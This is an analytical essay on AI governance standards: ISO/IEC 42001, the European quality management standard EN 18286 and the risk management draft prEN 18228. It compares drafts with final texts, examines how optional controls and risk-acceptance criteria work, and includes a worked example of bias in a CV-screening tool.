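A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its work: its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal audits. It does not set limits for a product. The best-known examples are ISO 9001 on quality, first published in 1987, and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Mock and colleagues counted more than 60 management system standards in 2021.

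ISO management system standards share a template, the "harmonized structure", which ISO keeps in its supplement to Part 1 of the Directives. It fixes the clause numbers, clause titles, core text and common definitions so that a company can apply several standards in one management system. A committee can add text on its own subject, but to change or omit the common text it must justify the deviation to ISO's Technical Management Board, and few committees have a strong reason to do so.

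The template's influence is easy to see in the published text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). Twenty of its 26 definitions are the template's common terms, such as "policy", "audit" and "top management". The other six are:

- control;
- governing body;
- information security;
- AI system impact assessment;
- data quality;
- statement of applicability.

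SC 42's largest additions to the main clauses deal with assessing AI risks, treating them and assessing the impact of AI systems. Most of the AI-specific detail is in the annexes.

The fixed text matters most in the definition of risk. The template defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". The effect can be good or bad, and the definition does not specify who is affected. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act tied risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Mock and colleagues illustrated the difference with a provider that wants to maximise profit and finds that its system may discriminate against users. If paying compensation is cheaper than fixing the system, the provider can manage the risk to its own goals by setting aside a budget for claims.

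SC 42 could not easily replace the definition of risk, but it added requirements around it. Organisations using ISO/IEC 42001 must assess how their AI risks could affect individuals and societies as well as themselves. A note also allows them to adopt a definition of risk from their own sector. They still set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The mismatch with the AI Act is one reason Europe wrote its own quality management standard.

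### Controls that a company can leave out

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, which are measures that limit or change a risk. They cover nine areas, including data, the life cycle of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B explains how to put each control into practice. Both annexes are normative, but not every control is compulsory.

The clause on risk treatment in the standard from ISO/IEC sets out how an organisation chooses:

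1. It selects ways of treating the risks that it found in its risk assessment.
2. It determines which controls it needs for this and compares them with Annex A, to make sure that it has not missed a necessary one.
3. It adds controls of its own if those in Annex A are not enough.
4. It considers the guidance in Annex B.
5. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.
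6. It draws up a treatment plan. The designated management has to approve the plan and accept the risks that remain.

An organisation can justify excluding a control by showing that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary, or that no external requirement calls for it. It can exclude a control for one AI system or for all of them.

A recruitment software company, for example, might exclude the control on recording event logs because a recruiter reads every CV and the software only suggests an order. An auditor can object if the company's risk assessment mentions recruiters who accept the suggestions without reading the CVs. If the assessment is consistent with the exclusion and the justification is on file, the company can conform without keeping logs.

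This puts a control somewhere between a requirement and a recommendation. A company can decline a recommendation without explanation, but it has to give reasons for leaving out a control, and customers may ask to see them. It cannot leave out a requirement in the main clauses. The guidance in Annex B is weaker than a control, because the company has to consider it but does not have to justify each departure from it. Annex B takes up 25 of the standard's 51 numbered pages, compared with four for the controls and about twelve for the main requirements.

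Descriptions of the controls differ for this reason. Mock and colleagues described the controls in the 2021 working draft as recommendations. *Managing AI*, by the law firm CMS, described those in the DIS as optional, though a company needs a rationale for any it does not implement. Yet the DIS controls that CMS quotes contain "shall", as in "The organization shall document a policy for the development or use of AI systems." The "shall" binds a company only once it has decided it needs the control.

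If a committee moves a requirement from the main clauses to Annex A, the requirement becomes weaker because a company can then justify leaving it out. The usual checks for changes between drafts, which compare the verbs and whether the text is normative, will not reveal this because both stay the same. Moving a provision from Annex A to the main clauses strengthens it, even if the wording is unchanged.

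The arrangement makes sense because ISO/IEC 42001 is open to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a laboratory training its own models to a shop with a chatbot on its website. With a fixed list, the committee would have had to either burden the shop with controls on acquiring training data or cut the list down to controls that suit everyone. Auditors also know the method from ISO/IEC 27001, which had 114 controls in an earlier edition and works the same way. The law can also make a control harder to avoid. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs, so they could not claim that no external requirement calls for them.

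### From the drafts to the 2023 standard

According to AI Standards Hub's page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, SC 42 began its project on management systems in August 2020, and the draft international standard appeared in November 2022. The British comment period ended on 2 January 2023. ISO and IEC opened the final ballot on 6 October 2023 and published the standard on 18 December.

No complete set of versions is public. ISO and IEC sell the standard, and the free previews stop partway through the main clauses. Information about the drafts comes from previews, CMS's quotations and a study by Mock and colleagues, whose institute, Fraunhofer IAIS, sits on the German committee that follows SC 42. Microsoft was a sponsor of the study, but the study describes the draft in detail and identifies the parts of the text it covers. These sources are enough to compare individual passages, but not to calculate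 percentages like those for the recruitment clause.

| Passage | Earlier text | 2023 standard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, activities | DIS: develop or use AI systems | Develop, provide or use | Wider wording |
| Scope, purpose | DIS: meet "applicable regulatory requirements" | Meet "applicable requirements" | No requirement affected |
| Impact assessment, main duty | DIS: shall assess the potential consequences | Shall define a process for assessing them | Result replaced by a procedure, unless another clause carries the duty |
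| Impact assessment, content | DIS: consequences of deployment and intended use | Also of foreseeable misuse | Strengthening |
| Definition of impact assessment | FDIS: impacts on "individuals (and groups of individuals)" | On "individuals, groups of individuals, or both" | Possibly narrower |
| Climate change | FDIS: absent | Shall determine whether it is a relevant issue | Addition |

Impact assessment has the longest traceable history of any provision, and it became more prominent during drafting. In 2021, Mock and colleagues described it mainly as part of the annex of controls, and their summary of the main requirements lists risk assessment but no separate impact assessment. By the DIS, it had its own clause (6.1.4) in the main text as well as a control. If their summary is complete, companies could originally have excluded impact assessment, and SC 42 removed that option.

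The change from "shall assess" to "shall define a process for assessing" is unlikely to have removed the duty to do the assessment. The published standard has a second clause on impact assessment, 8.4, which probably contains that duty. It is in the chapter on operation, where the template deals with carrying out what an organisation has planned. Adding foreseeable misuse is a clear gain. An assessment of recruitment software, for example, now has to consider an employer using it to choose people for dismissal, if the provider could have foreseen this.

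Under this clause of the DIS, an organisation had to document the results and make them available to relevant interested parties "where appropriate". The free preview of the published standard ends before the matching passage, so readers would need a paid copy to check whether sharing the results is still required.

Neither change to the scope altered a duty, because a scope contains no duties. The word "regulatory" was removed before the final ballot opened, and the drafts contain no explanation. The remaining phrase, "applicable requirements", also appears in the template's text on policies, so the editors may have been matching the scope to the template. The standard still mentions "applicable legal requirements, including prohibited uses of AI" in a note, so the deletion should not be read as a retreat from regulation.

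ISO/IEC's marked-up version of the final draft, dated 22 September 2023, shows how editors apply the rules on verbs. In the introduction, "It is important that" the management system "is integrated" with the organisation's processes became "should be integrated". A few words later, "need to be considered" became "should be considered". Neither sentence was ever a requirement, so counting new "shoulds" would wrongly suggest that two requirements had been weakened. Much of the other visible mark-up is spelling and standard text about patents.

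Two of the changes came after ISO/IEC (2023) sent the text to the final ballot, when national bodies could no longer propose technical changes. The new wording, "individuals, groups of individuals, or both", could let an organisation assess the impact on individual applicants and ignore the impact on older applicants as a group. A heading in Annex B changed in the same way, from "individuals and groups of individuals" to "individuals or groups of individuals". An editor may only have been tidying the grammar, and an auditor may interpret both versions the same way. Still, the edit changed the definition of one of the standard's main safeguards without a further ballot.

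The sentence on climate change is a new requirement, though a light one, since an organisation can decide that the issue is not relevant and do nothing further. The standard includes no explanation of how the sentence was added, but ISO added the same wording to many of its other management system standards in February 2024, which suggests that it came from the template and not from SC 42. If so, the template can add a "shall" to a standard after the last vote, as well as keep out a committee's own wording.

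The annexes are harder to compare. Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024), an identical Australian edition, has headings for 38 controls in its contents list. Cohlmia (2023), in *ISO 42001*, a blog post for the consultancy BARR Advisory, counted 39 in what was then "the current draft". The marked-up final draft already had the same 38 headings more than two months before the post appeared. SC 42 might have deleted or merged a control, but a miscount is just as likely, so the post's figure alone is not enough to record a deletion.

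The headings support a firmer finding on Annex C, which suggests objectives for an organisation's AI work. Mock and colleagues and Cohlmia both list eleven objectives from earlier drafts. The published annex also has eleven, but it omits "availability", meaning that a system works when people need it, and adds "environmental impact". Annex C is informative, so the swap changed no one's duties. The contents list does not show whether SC 42 dropped availability or covered it under another heading, such as security.

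There is little public evidence about the controls themselves. CMS quotes four from the DIS, on writing an AI policy, aligning it with other policies, reviewing it and assessing the impact of AI systems. The published standard keeps the titles of the first three and has an entry on impact assessment under the same number, B.5.2. Titles don't show a control's verbs or details, so a control could have become much weaker under the same title.

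### Other SC 42 documents

ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on the impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. SC 42 published it in May 2025, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers it closer in spirit to the EU's concern with fundamental rights than ISO/IEC 42001 is. It recommends rather than requires, so a comparison of its drafts would have to look for lost recommendations and detail, as with NIST's texts.

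Someone willing to pay can make such a comparison. DIN's *Information technology*, the German standards body's page for the project, lists a draft from February 2024 and another from February 2025. The free material is much less useful. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, a table that matches the DIS with NIST's own risk framework, gives clause titles such as "Allocating responsibilities", "Approval process" and "Monitoring and review". These titles show that the DIS covered the subjects, but not whether SC 42 later weakened the advice under them.

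A committee can also change the type of document. ISO/IEC allow it to publish a technical specification when there is disagreement over a full standard or the subject is still developing. The committee must then review the specification within three years, aiming to turn it into a full standard if possible.

SC 42 has used document types that rank below a full standard for subjects close to safety. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, is a technical specification on controllability, meaning whether a person or another system can take control of an AI system. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published the same year, is a technical report on using AI in functions that protect people from machinery and other hazards. Neither document was necessarily demoted from a full standard. The committee may have chosen these types from the beginning because the methods were too new for one.

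To tell whether a document was downgraded, one can compare the document type in the original project proposal with the type the committee published. National standards bodies' catalogues sometimes preserve the original type. DIN's page, for instance, gives the planned number of the impact assessment project as "ISO/IEC 42005", without the letters TS or TR, and SC 42 published it as a full standard under that number. Without a similar record for the documents on controllability and functional safety, their lower status is not evidence that anyone weakened them.

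## The European quality management standard, draft against final

EN 18286:2026 describes how a provider of AI systems can organise its work so that the systems comply with the AI Act. It is the first harmonised standard for the Act, so outsiders can for the first time compare an Enquiry draft with a text that the Commission has accepted. The whole October 2025 draft, prEN 18286, is free to read, but national standards bodies sell the final text. The Estonian body charges €32.24, and its free catalogue entry gives the scope but not the clauses (EVS, 2026). The public evidence is therefore good on the standard's scope, fair on its structure and thin on the wording of individual duties.

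### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Article 17 of the Act lists thirteen elements that a high-risk provider's quality management system must contain, from a compliance strategy to procedures for reporting serious incidents. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a webinar for the British standards body BSI, compared the main elements with the two existing management standards.

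| Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 offers | ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design controls and tests for each AI system | General rules on making products | Requirements for processes, and controls that a company can leave out |
| Procedures for managing data | Nothing | Controls that a company can leave out |
| Monitoring of systems after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
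| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Nothing |

BSI sells training and audits for these standards, so it gains if companies see a gap between them. The entry on incidents is also a little unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which has a control on telling users about incidents. But a company can leave that control out if it justifies doing so, and the control does not set deadlines for reports to authorities.

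An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines an organisation and its management system, while EN 18286 covers a defined set of AI systems, each of which must comply with the Act. So a well-run company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell recruitment software that violates the Act.

CEN-CENELEC's October draft also replaced the definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which had caused trouble in ISO/IEC 42001. The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. Under this definition, a provider that has set money aside for discrimination claims would still have a risk to manage. "Quality" now means that a system fulfils regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations.

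Notes in JTC 21's draft identify the passages on top management, quality policy, quality objectives and corrective action as modified ISO/IEC 42001 text. Europe has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 itself as a European standard, though not a harmonised one, and EVS lists EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 as valid from 1 April 2026.

### What the October 2025 draft required

A provider of recruitment software following the draft would have worked roughly as follows:

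1. It identifies the legal requirements that apply to its software.
2. For each of the Act's seven "essential requirements", such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy, it chooses a way to comply. It can use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification adopted by the Commission, another standard or a solution of its own.
3. If it chooses another standard or its own solution, it justifies the choice and documents objective evidence that the result meets the law.
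4. It translates the legal requirements into features that its engineers can build and verify.
5. It writes test plans, sets limits for acceptable results and tests the software before release.
6. It monitors the software after sale, drawing on feedback from the people affected.
7. It investigates serious incidents and reports them to the authorities.

Nearly all of these duties are procedures. The draft requires "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting test results but lets the provider choose them, including any limit on errors like the 5% in the imaginary recruitment standard. Article 17 mostly requires policies and procedures, so the absence of fixed limits in the draft does not show that JTC 21 had removed stricter ones.

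The draft's most prominent fixed numbers are its deadlines for reporting incidents, which come from the Act. They are two days if critical infrastructure is involved, 10 days after a death and 15 days in other cases. The Act as adopted in 2024 also applied the two-day deadline to a "widespread infringement", which the draft's list omits.

Several protections were already optional when the public first saw the text. The provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, both when it conceives a system and when it validates it. This is only a recommendation, and a provider can follow it by considering consultation and deciding against it. An example under the same clause describes consulting workers about a system for recruiting or managing them as "essential", but examples are not binding. A provider could therefore meet these two clauses without speaking to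 a worker or job applicant before release.

JTC 21's earlier working drafts are not public, so nobody outside can tell whether these provisions were once requirements. For two others, the ISO/IEC text offers a substitute for the missing history:

- The draft says that a provider "can" set up a process for people to report concerns about its AI work, and notes that it adapted the passage from ISO/IEC 42001. The control there uses "shall", though a company can justify excluding it.
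- Clause 10.3 says that the provider "should" continually improve its quality management system. The matching sentence in ISO/IEC 42001, which comes from the ISO template, uses "shall".

Both are weaker than the texts they were modelled on. The second also conflicts with clause 4.1 of the same draft, under which the provider "shall" continually improve the system.

### What changed after the Enquiry

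CEN's public catalogue entry, *EN 18286* (2026), gives the final scope, and EVS gives the same wording. The best free evidence for the structure is a slide by Naderi and colleagues that goes through the standard clause by clause. The slide cites the FprEN, the text for the Formal Vote, and uses clause numbers, such as 8.9.2 and 9.7, that do not exist in the October draft. The list has no gaps and its percentages add up to 100, so it probably covers every numbered subclause.

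| Passage | October 2025 draft | Later text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, activities | Define, implement, maintain and improve a system | Define, implement and maintain it | No duty directly affected |
| Scope, users | Organisations that provide AI systems | The same, but "primarily" those providing high-risk systems, in any sector | Narrower focus |
| Definition of "provider" (3.2.5) | One note | A second note, which BSI's slide links to high-risk providers | Possibly narrower scope |
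| Improvement (10.3) | A recommendation | Clause 10 ends at 10.2 | Recommendation deleted or moved |
| Planning of changes (10.4) | Several requirements | Clause 10 ends at 10.2 | Relocation or deletion |
| Clauses 4 to 10 as a whole | 30 subclauses | 32 subclauses | Additions, splits or both |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the standard's publication, gives no reason for any of these changes, and neither do the catalogue entries or BSI's slides. The explanations below are therefore guesses based on the texts.

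A plausible reason for the narrower focus is that Article 17 binds only providers of high-risk systems. Other companies can still use the standard, but they get less from it. Naderi and colleagues estimate that for a provider without high-risk systems, 47% of the clauses work unchanged, 37% need reinterpretation, and 16%, including the compliance strategy, lose their content because the legal duties behind them do not apply. They think a certificate for such a provider would show very little about "quality" as the standard defines it.

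The removal of "improvement" from the scope and the earlier end of clause 10 both suggest that JTC 21 dropped continual improvement, which Article 17 does not explicitly require. But the draft's binding duty to improve continually was in clause 4.1, not 10.3. The draft also required top management to commit to continual improvement in the quality policy and the provider to supply resources for it. If those passages survived, deleting 10.3 removed a contradiction but no requirement, whereas JTC 21 deleted a real duty if it also cut "continually improve" from 4.1.

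The apparent removal of clause 10.4 matters more, although it is easier to overlook. The clause required providers to document how they manage changes to the quality system, to assess how each process change affects every AI system covered, and to consider whether their processes still fit whenever a new AI system came into scope. JTC 21 may well have moved these duties to another clause, because the later text has more subclauses than the draft. It would be premature to call them deleted until someone has looked for them in the full text.

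### Apparent changes to check in the full text

Some headings and terms also appear to have changed. The free catalogue entries do not confirm these changes, and some of them would matter much less than they seem to.

| Apparent change | What the October draft contained | Label if the full text confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| No clause on environmental sustainability (8.6) | Two recommendations | Deletion, but no requirement lost |
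| No annex on other harmonised standards (Annex B) | Information only | Deletion of information |
| "Non-compliance" replaces "nonconformity" | A duty to correct any unmet requirement | Narrower scope, if the new term covers only breaches of law |
| A heading on retirement | A duty to plan for destroying or archiving data when a system is decommissioned | Relocation, unless the duties grew |
| A heading on identification | A duty to keep each version identifiable | Relocation, unless the duties grew |
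| A heading on continuous learning | Optional steps for planned changes, mostly with "can" | Strengthening, if "can" became "shall" |
| Annex A covers health and safety | An annex on fundamental rights whose text already mentions both | Little change, because the annex was informative |

It is hardest to tell whether the final standard kept the clause on environmental sustainability. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the product page for the British edition, lists the subject among those the standard covers. But the page also says the standard covers "improving" a quality management system, a word that the official scope no longer contains. BSI probably based the page at least partly on the draft, so it is weak evidence that the clause remains. The number 8.6 still appears in BSI's clause list, but JTC 21 renumbered that chapter and the number may now belong to another subject.

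Clause 8.6 of the draft said that providers "should" set up processes to find and reduce environmental impacts, and "should" give deployers information about them. A company could have ignored both and still conformed. The draft's binding text separately required providers to report serious incidents, which it defined to include serious harm to the environment. For high-risk systems, the Act leaves broader environmental aims mainly to voluntary codes of conduct. Removing the clause would therefore bring the standard closer to the law, but it would also remove the only part that addressed an AI system's ordinary environmental footprint.

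Annex B was poorly suited to a text that should last several years. It described standards still in development and contained mistakes. One entry listed a "conformity assessment framework" under the data governance standard's number, and the table of standards labelled both parts of the trustworthiness standard "Part 1". A note in the annex warned that the list would change and referred readers to the Official Journal. If the annex were deleted, providers would lose a convenient overview of the standards.

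Switching from "nonconformity" to "non-compliance" would need more care, because the draft uses the same word in several duties. It defines a nonconformity as a failure to meet any requirement, including the standard's own rules on paperwork. Clause 7.3 requires the provider to tell authorities, importers, distributors and deployers about nonconformities, as applicable. Read literally, this could require a provider to report minor filing errors to a regulator, and a term limited to breaches of law would solve that problem. But clause 9.6 uses the same word for the duty to find causes and correct them. If JTC 21 narrowed the term there too, a provider could leave a failure of its own quality system uncorrected until it led to a breach of law.

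The draft already dealt with retirement, identification and continuous learning, in clauses 8.5, 9.1 and 9.3, so comparing only the contents lists would wrongly count their possible new headings as three additions. The final text could add the most on continuous learning. The draft says that providers "can" describe planned changes to a learning system in the technical documentation, while the Act requires a description where such changes apply.

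### The legal check and Annex ZA

The European Commission requested the standard in Implementing Decision C(2023)3215 of May 2023, more than a year before the Act took effect, and told CEN and CENELEC which subjects to cover. The Commission amended the request on 14 January 2025, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN's catalogue lists the two versions as mandates M/593 and M/613.

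Commission officials do part of the assessment before a harmonised standard is cited. The Commission generally also relies on outside specialists, called HAS (harmonised standards) consultants, who compare drafts with the legal requirements and report gaps, vague wording and claims in Annex ZA that the clauses do not support. Their assessments are advisory, and the Commission decides whether to cite the standard. CEN-CENELEC's announcement does not mention an assessment of EN 18286, so it is unclear whether a consultant prompted any of the changes.

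The check gives a committee a reason to connect its clauses to the law, since only the normative clauses listed in Annex ZA can give a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's October draft made these connections:

| Part of the AI Act | Subject | Clauses in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Technical documentation | 8.7.1 |
| Article 17(1), first sentence | Having a quality management system | 4.1–4.4, 5.1, 5.3 |
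| Article 17(1)(a) and (e) | Compliance strategy, choice of standards | 4.4, parts of 9.3 |
| Article 17(1)(b) to (d) | Design, development and testing | 8.3, 8.4 |
| Article 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management | 8.1, if the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(1)(h) and (i) | Monitoring after sale, serious incidents | 9.4, 9.5 |
| Article 17(1)(j) to (m) | Communication, records, resources, accountability | 4.5, 5.3, 7.1, 7.3, 8.7, 9.2 |
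| Article 17(2) | Proportionality to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |

The annex mainly covers Article 17(1), plus the basic duty in Article 11(1) to draw up technical documentation. It leaves out the Act's detailed requirements on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, which other standards are supposed to cover. A recruitment software company that follows EN 18286 perfectly can therefore show that it has an orderly system for managing risk, but not that it handles the risk to applicants well enough. The condition in the annex's row on risk management makes this explicit. The European risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still in development when the Commission cited EN 18286, so providers had to satisfy that condition by other means.

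If the published annex no longer includes the row on Article 72, a provider loses the presumption of conformity for that article, even if the monitoring duties in the standard are unchanged. Providers need to check the published annex, and any restriction in the Commission's decision, before relying on a row from the draft.

It is also unclear whether the rows on Article 17 can support a presumption of conformity. The draft defines "essential requirements" as those in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 11 but not Article 17. Article 40 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also ties the presumption for high-risk systems to Section 2. On a strict reading, the row on technical documentation, which Article 11 covers, would have the firmest legal basis. CEN-CENELEC nevertheless presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17, and BSI advertises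 a presumption of conformity with the Act.

Twelve of the draft's 30 subclauses do not appear in Annex ZA. They include environmental sustainability, improvement and the planning of changes, and the missing link to the law is a plausible reason for removing or moving these three. The twelve also include staff competence, corrective action and the review of the quality system, all of which contain requirements. A clause can be useful, and binding on anyone who claims conformity, without matching a sentence in the Act, but nobody can defend it against a proposed cut by pointing to a legal benefit.

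### The Formal Vote and the citation

JTC 21 held a Formal Vote, although the October 2025 measures would have let it publish without one after a positive Enquiry. According to CEN's catalogue, the Enquiry began on 30 October 2025 and the Formal Vote closed on 11 June 2026, nearly six months before the due date for that stage. The new scope and the extra note on "provider" suggest that JTC 21 had accepted technical changes, which normally require a Formal Vote, but no public document confirms that this is why it held one.

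CEN does not give the number of comments or the countries' votes, but some German comments may have come too late to influence the text. A 12-week Enquiry from 30 October would have ended on 22 January 2026, and a 16-week one on 19 February. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft in German and English on 20 February and accepted comments until 20 April. If the Formal Vote lasted the usual eight weeks, it had opened by 16 April, so comments from the last days of the German consultation would have arrived after JTC 21 had fixed the wording. DIN may have collected other comments earlier on the English text.

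CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and EVS lists the Estonian edition as valid from 3 August. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 contained the citation that took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

There is no public sign of a substantive change between the vote and publication. CEN's entry still lists the closed vote as the current stage, and its scope is identical to the one EVS gives for the published standard. The rules also leave little room for substantive changes after the vote. But a matching scope does not rule out a small change to a clause or a note, like the late edits to ISO/IEC 42001.

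### Did the standard lose safety content?

JTC 21 may have removed safeguards to get the first AI Act standard finished. The narrower focus, the removal of "improvement" from the scope and the possible loss of the environmental clause give this reading some support. A company with a low-risk system now has a standard written mainly for others. The case will be much stronger if the duties in clause 10.4 turn out to be missing, because they were requirements that would have applied each time a provider changed its quality system.

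The other reading, that JTC 21 fitted the text to the Act, explains the confirmed changes better. Article 17 covers high-risk providers, does not mention continual improvement and does not include environmental sustainability among its thirteen elements. The text for the vote had 32 subclauses against the draft's 30, so the committee did not simply cut everything without a row in Annex ZA. The consumer organisation ANEC, which took part from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, has not treated the result as a defeat. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which describes ANEC's part, promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, but an announcement of this kind is unlikely to say much about losses.

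A standard can lose safety content by fitting the law closely. A committee that wants its standard cited has little reason to keep a safeguard that the Act does not require, even if nobody objects to it. On the public evidence, the provisions most exposed to such cuts were recommendations, so no loss of binding duties between the Enquiry and publication can be shown. The more serious weaknesses, such as optional consultation before release and an optional channel for reporting concerns, were already in the draft before the Enquiry began.

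## Acceptable risk in the European risk management draft

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not set a level or say who decides. JTC 21's risk management standard, prEN 18228, has to turn this duty into provisions that an auditor can check. The Enquiry draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), leaves the decision to the provider. Its scope requires providers to set objective risk acceptability criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the risk left after their safeguards is acceptable. The document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

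No public evidence suggests that the committee once had limits and removed them. No known earlier version contains a limit, the Act never had one, and the sentence has a precedent in the rules for medical devices.

### The medical device model

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, contains the same sentence in its scope, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". The draft does not credit ISO 14971 for the sentence, but we can safely infer that the draft borrowed it. JTC 21 also took its definition of "risk management file" from the European edition of ISO 14971 and adapted its definition of "risk management" from a guide for writers of medical device standards.

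The two standards also share most of their structure, from management responsibilities and staff competence to information collected after sale. JTC 21 added a clause on testing and gave the acceptability criteria their own clause, which is about four pages long.

The draft has no heading that corresponds to ISO 14971's on benefit-risk analysis, which lets a manufacturer accept a risk above its own limit if further safeguards are impracticable and the medical benefits outweigh the risk. The patient who bears a device's risk usually also gets its benefit, whereas hiring software mainly benefits the employer and puts applicants at risk. That would be a good reason to leave the analysis out, but CEN and CENELEC have not published a reason, and a similar test may appear under another heading.

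A general standard for medical devices can leave the levels of acceptable risk open because it covers everything from plasters to pacemakers, and more specific standards set limits for many products. AI has few such specific standards so far, so the lack of numbers matters more in prEN 18228 than in the medical device standard it is modelled on, even though both use the same sentence.

The medical device standard also shows that the Commission can make a test of acceptable risk stricter without specifying how much risk is acceptable. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Commission required a change for Europe that made manufacturers reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". The researchers' survey of industry responses found that companies no longer knew when they had reduced risks enough. The rule seemed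 to encourage them to hide their cost-benefit analyses rather than stop doing them. The AI Act's wording is slightly softer, since it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible".

### Why Europe did not use ISO/IEC 23894

SC 42 had already published a standard on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894. The OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), a catalogue entry, describes it as guidance that any organisation can adapt and use alongside ISO 31000, the general risk standard. As guidance, it contains no requirements for an auditor to check.

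The larger problem is that ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same mismatch. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, raised this objection when it compared international AI standards with the Act.

JTC 21 came to a similar conclusion. It declined to develop the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO/IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The scope of prEN 18228 now says the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", and its introduction defines risk in terms of harm, as the quality management draft does. An informative annex still covers ISO 31000, presumably for companies that use both standards.

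### How the process works

Suppose Company A and Company B license the same CV-screening model and each sells it under its own name, which makes both of them providers. Each expects 10,000 qualified applicants a year, of whom 1,000 have taken a career break, mostly to look after children. The model treats the break as missing experience, and it wrongly rejects 12% of these applicants and 4% of the others.

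The free sample of the draft has the headings of clauses 4 to 12 but not their text, so the steps below combine the headings with the draft's introduction, Article 9 and the method of ISO 14971.

1. **Criteria (clause 4.4).** Each company sets limits for individual risks and for all remaining risks together. Company A accepts a gap of up to 1 percentage point between the two groups' rejection rates, and Company B accepts up to 4. Both accept wrongful rejections of up to 5% across all qualified applicants.
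2. **Analysis (6.1 and 6.2).** They describe the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, then look for hazards, which are potential sources of harm. The hazard here is the way the model treats career breaks. It becomes a hazardous situation when a recruiter relies on the ranking without opening the CV, and the harm is a lost chance of a job.
3. **Estimation (6.3).** They estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The software will wrongly reject 120 applicants with a career break each year, 80 more than it would at the other group's rate.
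4. **Evaluation (7).** They compare the risk with their criteria. The gap is 8 points, too much for either company.
5. **Control (9.1 and 9.2).** They choose safeguards in order of preference. Article 9 puts changes to the design first, then protective measures against risks that the provider cannot eliminate, and then information and training for deployers. A warning in the manual therefore cannot replace a feasible repair. Both companies retrain the model, which cuts the rate for applicants with a career break to 7%.
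6. **Remaining risk (9.3).** The gap is now 3 points. Company B accepts it. Company A does not, and adds a human review of rejected CVs that show a career break. The reviewers rescue 40% of the applicants wrongly rejected, so the rate falls to 4.2%.
7. **Overall remaining risk (10).** Each company considers everything that is left, because several acceptable risks can be unacceptable together.
8. **Review and monitoring (11 and 12).** They review the process and collect information after sale. If Company B's gap rises to 6 points in use, it has to act.

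Testing has its own clause (8), which covers test plans, tests in real-world conditions and reports. The results feed into several of these steps.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap between the groups | 1 point | 4 points |
| Safeguards | Retraining and human review | Retraining |
| Wrongly rejected, with a career break | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| Wrongly rejected, others | 360 of 9,000 (4%) | 360 of 9,000 (4%) |
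| Wrongly rejected, all | 402 of 10,000 (4.0%) | 430 of 10,000 (4.3%) |
| Within its own criteria | Yes | Yes |

Both companies can conform, although Company B wrongly rejects 28 more people a year. The overall limit does little to protect applicants with a career break. Even the original software would have met it, with 480 wrongful rejections, or 4.8%, because these applicants are a small part of the total.

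Company B must base its number on objective criteria, and a one-page informative annex covers the evidence for them. The company might show that human recruiters produce a gap of 5 points. It must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft defines as accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. If most competitors used human review, an auditor could ask why Company B did not. Conformity also depends on whether the retraining reduced the risk as far as was feasible through design. Even if the company conforms, a court could still find that it had broken discrimination law.

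A fixed limit would make the two products comparable and stop a provider from choosing a limit that is convenient for it. But no single limit suits every high-risk system, and even for one use, such as hospital triage, the right limit depends on what happens to the patients afterwards. NIST's risk framework likewise lets the organisation choose its own "risk tolerance".

As a compromise, a standard could specify how providers must justify their limits without setting the limits itself. For example, it could require them to compare results between groups or publish their criteria. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* takes a related approach, proposing tests for whether safeguards are appropriate and state of the art. Clause 4.4 may already contain some rules like these. How strict they are will matter more to applicants than the lack of a numerical limit.

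### What changed before the Enquiry

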